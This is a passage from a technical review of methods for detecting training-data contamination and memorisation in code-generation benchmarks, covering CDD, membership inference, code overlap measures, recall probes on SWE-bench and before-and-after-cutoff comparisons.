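This result is based on very few correct programs. StarCoder-7B's pass@3 on the leaked problems was 13.3%, three times its pass@1, which means no problem had more than one correct program. If the model wrote three programs per problem, the published percentages fit either 6 correct programs for 45 problems or 12 for 90. A model that had memorised a solution would probably produce it more than once. The leaked problems may also have been easier, since people tend to post solutions to popular exercises. The comparison suggests that leakage helped, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

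### Repeated answers and the CDD formula

CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution) needs only the model's answers. Dong and colleagues designed it assuming that a model's answers to a repeated prompt will vary unless the model has memorised one.

The researcher first sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero and records the model's answer, $s_0$. The model then answers the same prompt n more times, usually 50, at a temperature of 0.8. For each new answer $s_i$, a program calculates the edit distance, ED, which is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn it into $s_0$. The share of answers at distance d is

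$$\rho^*(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{ED}(s_i, s_0) = d\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Adding up the shares for small distances gives the peakedness of model M on prompt x:

$$\mathrm{Peak}(M; x) = \sum_{d=0}^{\alpha \cdot l} \rho^*(d)$$

Here l is the length of the longest answer, capped at 100 tokens, and α sets how close an answer must be. CDD labels the task as leaked if the peakedness is above a threshold, ξ. By default, α is 0.05 and ξ is 0.01. If the longest answer has 100 tokens, an answer counts as close when it differs from $s_0$ by at most five tokens. One close answer out of 50 gives a peakedness of 0.02, which is enough for CDD to label the task as leaked.

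Dong and colleagues argue that two of a model's answers are very unlikely to share a long run of tokens by chance. If the model's tokens have an average probability of 0.95, two answers share the same 100 consecutive tokens less than 1% of the time. The argument is weaker for short functions, because at the same probability the chance of agreement over 20 tokens is 36%. RepoExec's Hadoop function, `return hadoopcli().version.lower()`, is shorter still, so a model could easily repeat it without having memorised it.

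Dong and colleagues tested CDD on models of about 7 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained on HumanEval. CDD classified 71.5% of cases correctly, compared with 56.3% for the best alternative. It also did better than the alternatives when the training data contained reworded versions of the problems, which text matching tends to miss.

### The 2.18%, 7.2% and 41.47% leak rates

Li and colleagues used CDD on EvoCodeBench and found a leak rate of 2.18% for GPT-4, or six tasks out of 275. Li, Gao and Zhang report 7.2% for GPT-4o on MRG-Bench. Both papers compare their results with a rate of 41.47% for HumanEval, but attribute that figure to different models.

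Dong and colleagues measured the 41.47% rate on version 1106 of the ChatGPT API, so Li and colleagues are right to attribute it to GPT-3.5. Their headline drop from 41.47% to 2.18% compares two different models, but GPT-3.5's own rate on EvoCodeBench was even lower, at 1.75%.

Dong and colleagues also used stricter settings for ChatGPT, with α at 0 and ξ at 0.2, so a task was flagged only if more than ten of the 50 answers matched $s_0$ exactly. The default settings would have flagged at least as many HumanEval tasks, so the 41.47% is comparable only with rates measured under the same settings.

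Difficulty affects the rates too. ChatGPT passed 72.48% of the HumanEval exercises, and a model may give similar answers each time to an easy task. To test this explanation, Dong and colleagues changed the function signatures and example tests and translated the descriptions into German, French and Chinese. The leak rate fell to 10.97% and pass@1 to 46.84%. This is good evidence that the original wording triggered memorised answers, although the translations may also have made the tasks harder.

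CDD flagged none of the 90 easy programming-contest problems used as a clean comparison, all of which date from after ChatGPT's training data ended. But ChatGPT passed only 7.9% of them, so its answers would probably have varied anyway. EvoCodeBench has the same problem, since GPT-4 passed only about a fifth of its tasks even with the local file.

A low leak rate also doesn't show that a benchmark was absent from the training data. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained small models on known benchmark answers and tested whether CDD could detect this. The table shows the HumanEval results for the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model and trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and should be lower for text the model was trained on.

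| Training method | Copies of each leaked problem | CDD accuracy | Perplexity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| Larger adapter | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| All parameters | 1 | 52% | 64% |
| All parameters | 10 | 72% | 100% |

Sela tested CDD on three benchmarks. When the training data contained each problem only once, CDD's accuracy was between 50% and 53% for every training method on all three benchmarks, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the small adapter, the model learned from the leaked data but still varied its answers, so CDD did no better than chance.

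Larger models memorise more easily, so CDD should work better on GPT-4 than on these models. Still, the 2.18% for EvoCodeBench is the share of tasks on which GPT-4's answers were unusually alike, not the share of tasks in GPT-4's training data, so it doesn't support Li and colleagues' description of the benchmark as "leakage-free".

Perplexity failed to identify leaked samples on StarCoder, although it looks like the better test in Sela's results. Zhou and colleagues took 1,300 samples, half of them leaked, and ranked them by perplexity. Only 40% to 50% of the samples with the lowest perplexity had leaked, no better than picking at random. The leaked samples were among hundreds of millions of files in StarCoder's training data, whereas Sela's models had just been trained on a few hundred problems. The clean samples were also unusually hard to distinguish from the leaked ones, because they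 came from pairs that the automatic search had flagged and people had then rejected.

### Membership inference with a shadow model

Membership inference combines several weak signals to estimate whether a model trained on a particular sample. A classifier for this purpose has to learn from labelled examples, but outsiders don't know which samples a commercial model trained on. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, get the labels from a second model, called a shadow model, whose training they control. Their method, CGMIA, has five steps:

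1. Fine-tune the shadow model on some of the benchmark's samples, the "members", and hold back an equal number as "non-members".
2. Have the shadow model write code for both groups.
3. Measure each answer's similarity to the reference solution, its test pass rate and its perplexity, and use another model to turn the generated and reference code into embeddings.
4. Train a classifier to separate members from non-members by these measurements.
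5. Give the benchmark's prompts to the model under investigation, take the same measurements, and let the classifier estimate which samples were in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested CGMIA with four models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, including repository-level ones. For each model, it beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 0.09 to 0.13 in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sample from the training data above a random sample from outside it. It also identified more than 65% of the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's training data. This detection rate is useful only if the classifier flags few samples that were not in the training data, since a classifier that flagged every sample would find all 108.

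Test results help the classifier detect leakage because models tend to pass leaked tasks more often. But a strong model can also pass a task because it is good at programming, and the classifier may mistake that for leakage, especially if the shadow model is weaker. A shadow model that has just been fine-tuned on a benchmark may also behave differently from a model that saw the same code once, early in its training. CGMIA also needs the probabilities of the generated tokens, which not every commercial service provides.

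### How much of the reference code the model reproduces

A more direct check is to compare the generated code with the developers' version. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in *E2E-SWE*, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which an agent writes a whole project from a specification. The set-up suits a memory test because the agent starts with an empty folder and has no internet access, so it can't copy the original project from its environment.

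The measure is 12-gram containment. A program slides a window of 12 tokens through each file, one token at a time, and collects the contents of every window. If $G_{12}$ is the collection from the generated code and $R_{12}$ the one from the reference, then

$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

A generated file of 111 tokens has 100 overlapping windows of 12 tokens. If its first 71 tokens match the reference exactly and the rest is new, 60 windows lie entirely within the matching part, so containment is 60%. If the model changes one token in the middle of that part, 12 of those windows no longer match, and containment falls to 48%. Renaming a variable that appears at least once in every 12 tokens would reduce containment to zero, even if the model had copied everything else.

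High containment is strong evidence of copying, but low containment doesn't rule it out. The measure also depends on how much code the model writes. A model that reproduced the whole original project and added the same amount of new code would score only about 50%.

The table shows results for 13 models. The last column compares each model's pass rate on tasks with more than 50% containment to its pass rate on the other tasks.

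| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| Eight other models | 11.1% to 33.3% | 0 | 0 | None above 50% |

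The eight models that never exceeded 50% overlap worked from the same specifications as Claude Fable 5. If the specifications had determined most of the code, those models' overlap should have been high too. Claude Fable 5's high overlap on 30 tasks, 16% of the benchmark, is therefore hard to explain without memory of the original projects.

High overlap did not clearly lead to more passes. Claude Opus 5 passed high-overlap tasks more often, but with only 25 of them, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. Even if memory caused the whole difference, it would have raised the model's overall score by only about 1.3 points. A project also has to pass every hidden test, so partial recall of its code may not be enough. Memory could still have had a larger effect if the high-overlap tasks were harder than the others, because recall might then have raised a pass rate that would otherwise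 have been below average.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to tasks that ask agents to reorganise existing code or write tests. The check measured the Jaccard similarity between the lines each successful agent added and those added in the reference solution. On the reorganisation tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were between 0.08 and 0.11.

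Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently. The low scores on test writing support this, but the reorganisation scores are harder to interpret. Moving a function to another file makes all its lines count as added, so two independent solutions can share many lines that came from the supplied repository. An average score of 0.51 could also mean either that every solution overlapped with the reference by about half, or that half were almost identical to it and half were almost entirely different. For this reason, E2E-SWE's counts of tasks above a threshold are more informative than averages.

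### Agreement across separate sessions

Cross-Context Verification, from Song, combines the two ideas of repeated answers and overlap with a reference. The model solves the same task several times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others. A program then measures how much the solutions differ from one another and how closely they match the developers' version. Let $a$ be the average similarity to the developers' version, $s$ the standard deviation of that similarity, and $m$ the average similarity between pairs of solutions. The contamination score is then

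$$0.5a + 0.3m + 0.2(1 - s)$$

Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

The experiment tested one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with five attempts at each of nine bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two Django tasks were convincing cases of recall. On django-11099, all five solutions were identical and their similarity to the developers' fix was 0.911, which gave a score of 0.956 (0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2). The other task scored 1.000. For both, the model wrote the fix within six seconds and without any analysis. In separate runs with the repository available, all ten fixes for these two tasks passed the tests.

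A third task, astropy-7606, scored 0.641 although its solutions had a similarity of only 0.283 to the developers' fix. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. The model may instead have found the same plausible answer five times.

The paper reports a perfect separation between contaminated and genuine tasks, with a p-value of 0.012, but Song sorted the tasks into these groups after seeing how the model behaved. Song moved one task that earlier reports had linked to memorisation into the genuine group, and moved astropy-7606 into the contaminated group. With the original labels, the separation is no longer perfect and the p-value rises to about 0.05. Song argues that the first task's original label was wrong for this model, because the earlier report concerned Claude Opus 4.5, and a task that one version has memorised may be new to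 another.

The score also depends on the system that runs the model. Song set the temperature to zero, so the variation between sessions came mainly from small differences in how the hardware processed each request. On a system that always returned the same answer, the last two terms of the formula would add up to 0.5, and a similarity of 0.2 to the developers' fix would reach the threshold. Eight of the nine tasks had at least that much similarity, including five of the six that Song classified as genuine. Sampling at a higher temperature, as CDD does, would make the test less dependent on the hardware.

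## Testing recall with the repository withheld

To test whether a model recalls a repository, researchers withhold its files and ask the model for a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the path of a file. They then check the answer against the real project. A correct answer must come from training or from a guess.

To find out how often guesses succeed, they ask the same kind of question about comparable projects or tasks that the model is less likely to have seen. Suppose that a model always answers correctly when it remembers the fact, and otherwise guesses correctly at the rate g measured on the comparison set. If it remembers a share m of the benchmark's tasks, its hit rate h on the benchmark is

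$$h = m + (1-m)\,g, \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{h-g}{1-g}$$

A hit rate of 70% on the benchmark and 50% on the comparison set gives an m of 0.4. This estimate is too high if the comparison tasks are harder to guess than the benchmark tasks, and too low if the model remembers some of the comparison tasks.

The main experiments of this kind use bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, so they bear on function generation only indirectly.

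### Naming the faulty file

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could give the path of one file that needed changing, based on the project's name and the text of an issue. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any file in the developers' fix. The projects in SWE-bench Verified average 764 Python files, so a random guess would almost never be correct. The models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the issues, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

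The comparison sets were other SWE-bench tasks, newer issues from the same projects, issues from seven outside projects such as NumPy and PyTorch, and two smaller benchmarks. The maximum on the outside projects is 53% in the paper's text but 56% in its chart.

In SWE-bench Verified, 27% of issues reveal the answer by mentioning a file path or including an import line. The table excludes these issues, and its last column shows the average score of the ten models.

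| Source of the issues | Issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Ten-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 365 | 70% | 66% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 158 | 63% | 65% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 160 | 50% | 47% | 39.0% |
| Seven outside projects | 182 | 47% | 42% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench (Python) | 38 | 42% | 50% | 32.7% |
| SWE-bench C# | 64 | 18% | 25% | 12.1% |

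Liang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of both memory of the particular tasks in SWE-bench Verified and general familiarity with SWE-bench's 12 projects. The table supports neither claim well. The average for Verified is less than two points above that for other SWE-bench tasks, and one version of GPT-4o did seven points better on the other tasks. If general familiarity with the 12 projects were the main cause, newer issues from those projects should also be much easier than issues from other projects, but the averages are almost the same.

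The large drop, 16 to 24 points for every model, is between older and newer issues from the same projects. This suggests that the models have memorised something about the older issues or the code at the time. For o3, the formula gives an m of 0.4 with the newer issues as the comparison set. Clearer descriptions can't explain much of the drop, because human reviewers screened Verified for clarity but the models scored nearly as well on the other SWE-bench tasks. The newer issues may still be harder in other ways, or developers may have moved files since the models' training, which would make a memorised path wrong.

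The outside projects are a poor control for memory. They are popular, and Liang and colleagues chose them partly because models had probably trained on them, so memory may have raised those scores too. Project size could have lowered them, since a project like PyTorch may have more files to choose from, but the paper compares file counts and issue lengths only for Verified, RefactorBench and the C# set.

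A model can also work out many paths without remembering the issue. For example, the faulty file in the Django issue "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None" is `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. Django users write `django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend` in their settings files, so anyone who knows the public API can name the file. Removing issues that contain paths or import lines doesn't remove cases like this one.

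In Python, a module's import name normally matches its file path. C# has no such rule, which may be one reason even the best model found only a quarter of the C# files. RefactorBench's instructions are short, averaging fewer than 15 tokens, yet Claude 4 Opus named a correct file for half of the benchmark's tasks. However, each task changes several files, and naming any one of them counted as correct.

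A correct path is therefore evidence that the model knows the project or its public API, but it doesn't show that the model remembers the fix.

### Reproducing a function and completing a fix

The second task in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* is closer to function generation. The researchers deleted every function that the developers' fix had changed, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked for the complete functions. The prompt included each missing function's name, although the paper describes this as a test without signatures or specifications.

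Each answer's score was the share of its five-token runs that also occur in the repaired function. A stock phrase such as `for i in range(` can match by chance, so only the differences between sets are informative. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap of the eight models tested, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on outside projects. o3-mini had named a correct file for 60% of the filtered issues, but its overlap on Verified was only 3.6%, so a model can evidently know where code belongs without being able to reproduce it.

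Liang and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the published solutions, but their appendix suggests that the models mostly remembered the functions as they were before the fix. On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's answers had a 34.9% overlap with the repaired functions and a 28.7% overlap with the faulty ones, a difference of only 6.2 percentage points. The two versions share most of their text, because a fix usually changes only a few lines. Some of the difference may also come from the model working out the repair from the issue. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the faulty version.

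In function generation, the reference solution is the function as it stood in the repository, so a model that had memorised the function could solve the task by reproducing it. This differs from bug fixing, where memorising the faulty function doesn't solve the task.

The third task gives the model only code. For each place a fix changed, the model sees the lines before it and continues from there. A benchmark task counts as compromised if the model reproduces the developers' new lines exactly in at least one of those places. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% (158 of 500) for Claude 4 Opus. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were between 17% and 19%.

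Liang and colleagues ran this task only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no estimate of how many matches came from guessing. Some changes are a single line, and a fix that changes several places gives the model several chances to match. Matching a line like `return None` would be little evidence of memory. But the fix for Django's username validator changed the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z`, to stop usernames from ending in a line break. A model that was guessing would probably write the more common `$`, so an exact match would be good evidence of memory.

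### Revealing the issue piece by piece

Before disguising the repositories of SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues tested what models remembered about its tasks. Human experts split each issue into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first received a few pieces and the task's identifier, such as `django__django-11999`, but no repository files, fix or tests. The experts checked each answer against the hidden reference material for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. They then either revealed more of the issue or stopped revealing it and asked the model for something more concrete.

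The experts sorted the results into four categories: no recall, recall of affected files or symbols, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the patch or tests. Recall of the patch or tests covered more than 18% of the tasks for every model, and the three kinds of recall together covered more than 65%.

Unlike a single question, revealing an issue gradually shows how little information the model needs. A model that names an obscure function after one vague sentence is more likely to be recalling it than a model given the full issue report.

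But the percentages depend heavily on human judgement. The experts knew the answers, decided which details counted as new and chose when to stop. Every extra round gave the model another chance to guess correctly and the experts another chance to see a match. The paper doesn't report how many experts judged each task or how often they agreed.

The staged study also has no comparison set. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, models named a correct file in a single attempt for 31% to 50% of the newer and outside issues, even when the issue text had no paths or import lines. The staged study counts file names as recall, so guessing and general knowledge could account for a large part of its 65%. The 18% is harder to explain that way because patch content is more specific, although a detailed issue can make a one-line fix fairly obvious.

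In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. They could have run the same procedure on those tasks as a control, with judges who didn't know which set each task came from, to see how often experts find "recall" of a fix that the model can't have seen.

A later result gives some support to the experts' judgements. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, and disguising the repositories lowered its score by 14.4 points, more than any other model's. The other models ran on all 500 tasks, so the larger drop could also be due to a difference between models.

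### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle memorised problems

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests as well as memorisation.

To look for memorisation, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the fix and the tests, and could try different prompts across 15 turns. One judge model graded how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't give an overall rate, so the examples don't show how common recall is.

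The examples also vary in what they prove. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier and wrote out the username validator's fix with the correct line numbers, a result that guessing can't plausibly explain.

GPT-5.2's prompt for the `authenticate()` task mentioned that the username might be `None`, and GPT-5.2 recalled that the fix also checks the password. But it put the new lines at the top of the method, before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so they would block some logins in projects that identify users by email address. Even an accurate memory of the new lines may therefore not produce a working fix.

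Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the public project beforehand, and the prompt had already described the behaviour that the fix removed. The quotation is strong evidence that the model had memorised the old file, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix. In Song's repeated trials, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 showed no sign of recalling this fix. The difference between versions may explain this, but a model may also recall code on request without using it to solve the task.

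The evidence about faulty tests comes from a separate OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3.

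Faulty tests mostly lower scores, but they can raise the score of a model that has memorised the project if they require something that only a model with prior knowledge of it would write. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A good solution that uses a different function name fails, but a model that has memorised the project can pass. OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

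OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of recall in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later found broken tasks in Pro, but that problem is separate from recall.

Anthropic still reports SWE-bench scores but checks them for memorisation. In its 2026 release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that its screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held with those problems excluded. The notes don't give the number of flagged problems or the scores without them. If both models have memorised the same problems, the lead can hold even though both scores are too high.

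Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a screen for memorised solutions. A Claude model reads each solution and estimates the probability that it came from memory. It counts copied code and distinctive comments as evidence, and discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If it flags a problem for one model, Anthropic removes that problem from every model's score. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead on all three versions of SWE-bench at every cut-off for removing problems. Testing every cut-off avoids an arbitrary choice, but the screen can still miss a remembered fix that the model has reworded.

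### Adapting the tests to function generation

Each of the bug-fixing tests has a natural equivalent for function generation.

| Bug-fixing test | Version for function generation | What could produce a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Name the faulty file | Name the target function's file, or the helpers it calls | Conventional names |
| Reproduce the repaired function | Write the function from the project's name and the function's name alone | Short or routine functions |
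| Continue from the lines before the fix | Continue from the first half of the developers' function | An opening that determines the rest |
| Reveal the issue in stages | Reveal the description one sentence at a time | Later sentences that give the answer away |

For `_cleanup_cache`, researchers could give a model the project's name and the function's signature and description, then ask which existing functions return the locations of the cache folders. They would count how often it named `_get_cache_dir` and `_get_cache_data_dir`, then repeat the question without the project's name or with another project's name. The description would stay the same, so a higher hit rate with the real name would point to knowledge of that project rather than clues in the description's wording. Changing the name is easier than assembling a matched set of other repositories.

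The runs without context on EvoCodeBench and DevEval already record how often models call repository functions they haven't been shown. Adding the project's name to the prompt in half of those runs would turn them into a test of recall.

The facts used to test recall have to be hard to guess, which rules out helpers with names like `send_request`. Luigi's `hadoopcli()` would be a better choice, because a model that produced it without being shown any of Luigi's code would almost certainly have memorised it.

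A right answer is stronger evidence of memorisation than a wrong answer is of its absence. OpenAI gave its probe 15 turns to find a prompt that worked, and a single question would probably have missed some of what the models had memorised. Withholding the repository also removes cues, such as familiar import lines, that might have triggered recall.

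## Repositories from before and after the training cutoff

If training on a project's code raises a model's score, the model should do better on code published before its training cutoff than on similar code published later. A time split tests this by comparing ordinary benchmark scores on the two groups. Researchers don't need to see the training data or ask the model what it remembers. The file-naming experiment on SWE-bench included a time split, in which models did 16 to 24 percentage points worse on newer issues from the same projects. However, older and newer code can also differ in ways unrelated to training, which weakens the method.

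### What the two groups must have in common

The gap between the two scores has two parts:

$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}} = \text{effect of exposure} + \text{effect of other differences}$$

The gap in scores between repositories from before and after the training cutoff measures exposure only if both groups would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. Researchers therefore have to match the tasks on difficulty, dependencies, domain, documentation and popularity.

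Repository size, dependencies on other files and subject area can each affect results a great deal. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had models write whole repositories from a system design. The models passed over 40% of the tests for repositories under 500 lines, but under 15% for those over 2,000. On REPOCOD, GPT-4o did more than three times as well on standalone functions as on functions that depend on other files. On EvoCodeBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed 38.89% of database tasks but only 11.67% of scientific engineering tasks.

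Popularity is probably the hardest property to match. An old project has had years to gather stars, copies and tutorials, while a new project with as many stars is likely to be about a fashionable subject. *ReCUBE* required repositories created after January 2025 to have at least 10,000 stars, and most of those selected are tools built around language models.

A second model can help to separate the two parts of the gap. Suppose that model A's training ended before the newer code appeared, and model B's training ended after it. The newer code may be harder for both models, but only A is certain not to have trained on it, so

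$$\text{exposure} \approx (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

If A passes 50% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones, and B passes 60% and 48%, the gaps are 20 and 12 points. About eight points of A's gap can then be attributed to exposure, assuming that the other differences between the old and new tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, and that B learned as much from the newer code as from the older code.

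### GPT-4's fall from 53% to 21%

The second EvoCodeBench paper makes an informal comparison of this kind. GPT-4 passed 53.04% of the tasks on DevEval and 20.73% on EvoCodeBench when given the code above and below the missing function. Li and colleagues conclude that EvoCodeBench is more challenging and that earlier benchmarks "might have been leaked".

DevEval and EvoCodeBench are matched for dependencies but differ in many other ways. In both, 73% of tasks have dependencies, with an average of 3.41 per task in DevEval and 3.46 in EvoCodeBench.

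| | DevEval | EvoCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 117 leading PyPI packages | 25 repositories, at most six months old, with more than 50 stars |
| Date of the code | Releases current in November 2023 | October 2023 to March 2024 |
| Domains | Ten popular PyPI topics | Ten domains, with 44% of tasks in scientific engineering |
| Task descriptions | Written by developers | Written by GPT-4 |

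The benchmarks don't fall neatly into those from before the training cutoff and those from after it. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, and Li and colleagues downloaded DevEval's projects seven months later, so some of DevEval's functions may also be absent from that data.

The difference in domains explains only a small part of the drop. Given only the code above the function, GPT-4 passed 17.45% of EvoCodeBench tasks and 47.44% of DevEval tasks. Its EvoCodeBench score would rise to about 22.8% if the seven domains with at least ten tasks counted equally. Even in its best EvoCodeBench domain, GPT-4 scored below its DevEval average.

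GPT-4's descriptions could also have contributed to the 32-point fall, because they sometimes left out necessary details, such as an algorithm's settings. But judges rated them at least as good as newly written human ones for 266 of EvoCodeBench's 275 tasks, so poor writing is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

The runs without context better indicate how much memorisation could explain. Without context, GPT-4's scores on the two benchmarks differ by only ten points. The other 22 points appear only when the prompt includes the surrounding file. Memorised solutions that GPT-4 could reproduce from the description alone therefore account for at most about a third of the fall, although the file could have led it to reproduce others.

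All eight models that Li and colleagues tested also fell by similar amounts, scoring between 56% and 70% lower than on DevEval. Harder tasks would produce this pattern, but so would training data that included DevEval's projects, if all eight models had been trained on them. Running a model trained after March 2024 on both benchmarks would help distinguish between these explanations. Without that control, the comparison is weak evidence of leakage and gives no estimate of its size.

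### RealClassEval's seen and unseen classes

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) used a more careful time split and found almost no benefit from exposure. It introduced RealClassEval, a set of 400 Python classes from real projects. Half are "seen" classes from the projects in CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code from 2019 that developers have often used for training. The other half are "unseen" classes from repositories created after March 31, 2025. The researchers applied the same filters for licences, activity and code quality to both halves.

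Seven models each wrote a whole class from a skeleton containing its method signatures and any descriptions. The prompt contained no other code from the repository, so the set-up resembles a no-context condition. The tool Pynguin generated the tests by running the original classes. The score is the average share of tests passed per class, which is more lenient than pass@1 because a partly correct class gets some credit.

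The models scored 25% to 34% on the real classes and 84% to 89% on ClassEval, a set of 100 handwritten classes. The gap is weak evidence about memorisation because ClassEval's classes are self-contained and their tests mostly check simple values, whereas the real classes often depend on objects from elsewhere in a project. ClassEval has also been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it.

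The comparison within the real code is more relevant. In the table, a positive difference means that the model did better on seen classes.

| Model | Seen minus unseen, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | +4.6 | −4.3 to +13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 | −9.5 to +7.6 |
| GPT-5 | −4.2 | −12.3 to +3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.6 | −12.9 to +3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | −6.1 | −14.4 to +2.8 |
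| GPT-4.1 | −6.3 | −14.0 to +2.1 |
| GPT-OSS | −9.1 | −17.5 to −0.5 |

Six of the seven models did slightly worse on the code they had probably seen. The only statistically significant difference was for GPT-OSS, which did worse on that code, whereas leakage would have made it do better. When Rahman and colleagues pooled all the tests instead of averaging by class, none of the differences was significant.

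### How large an effect the study could have missed

The confidence intervals extend about eight or nine points on either side of each estimate. A study this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 to 13 points. RealClassEval would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as GPT-4's 32-point fall, but it could easily have missed a five-point effect. With 1,000 classes in each half, the detectable difference would shrink to about five points.

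Rahman and colleagues report statistical power above 97%, but list limited power for small and medium effects as a weakness of the study. Power is probably that high because the difference between synthetic and real classes is so large.

For five of the models, the interval rules out a benefit of more than four points if the two halves are equally hard. They may not be, because the unseen classes average 188 lines and 3.7 methods, compared with 74 lines and 2.5 methods for the seen ones. The paper reports that these differences are not significant (p = 0.26 and 0.40). Those p-values are hard to reconcile with 200 classes in each half, since the difference in methods is more than six standard errors.

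The models did no better on seen classes than on unseen ones. Class length can't explain this, because the unseen classes were longer, which should have made the seen ones look easier. But the age of the seen classes could have hidden a benefit from exposure, if old projects fail more often for reasons such as outdated libraries. Unusual errors, outside the standard Python types that the researchers counted, made up 18% of failures on seen classes and 9% on unseen ones.

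The number of projects the classes come from is also uncertain. *OPENCLASSGEN* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026) lists only 12 for RealClassEval, although thousands of repositories passed the original filters. Classes from one project tend to share difficulties, so if 12 is correct, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

### Why exposure might not help

The label "seen" is an assumption, because Rahman and colleagues couldn't confirm that the models had trained on CodeSearchNet, which stores separate functions rather than whole classes. The models may still have trained on the complete files from other copies of GitHub, but a model may not be able to reproduce a file that appeared once among hundreds of millions. RealClassEval's projects needed only ten stars to be included, so most are probably far less familiar to the models than Django, the source of several of the clearest cases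 of recall.

The errors also suggest that the models had little usable memory of the seen projects. In Python, an `AttributeError` usually means that code tried to use an attribute or method that an object doesn't have. Remembering a project's names should prevent some of these errors, yet they made up 49% of failures on seen classes and 46% on unseen ones.

RealClassEval is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit from training on ordinary public code. It is weaker evidence about famous projects, or about prompts in which surrounding files might lead a model to recall code from its training data.

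### Time splits on shorter programming tasks

Time splits on other tasks give mixed results. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) grouped programming tasks by release date and found that GPT-4o's pass@1 was lower on tasks released after its training cutoff, by about 19 points in Java (to 32.8%) and about 14 points in Scala (to 21.6%). Scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed low and stable. This suggests contamination, because harder new tasks should have lowered scores in all four languages, although the OCaml and Haskell scores also had less room to fall.

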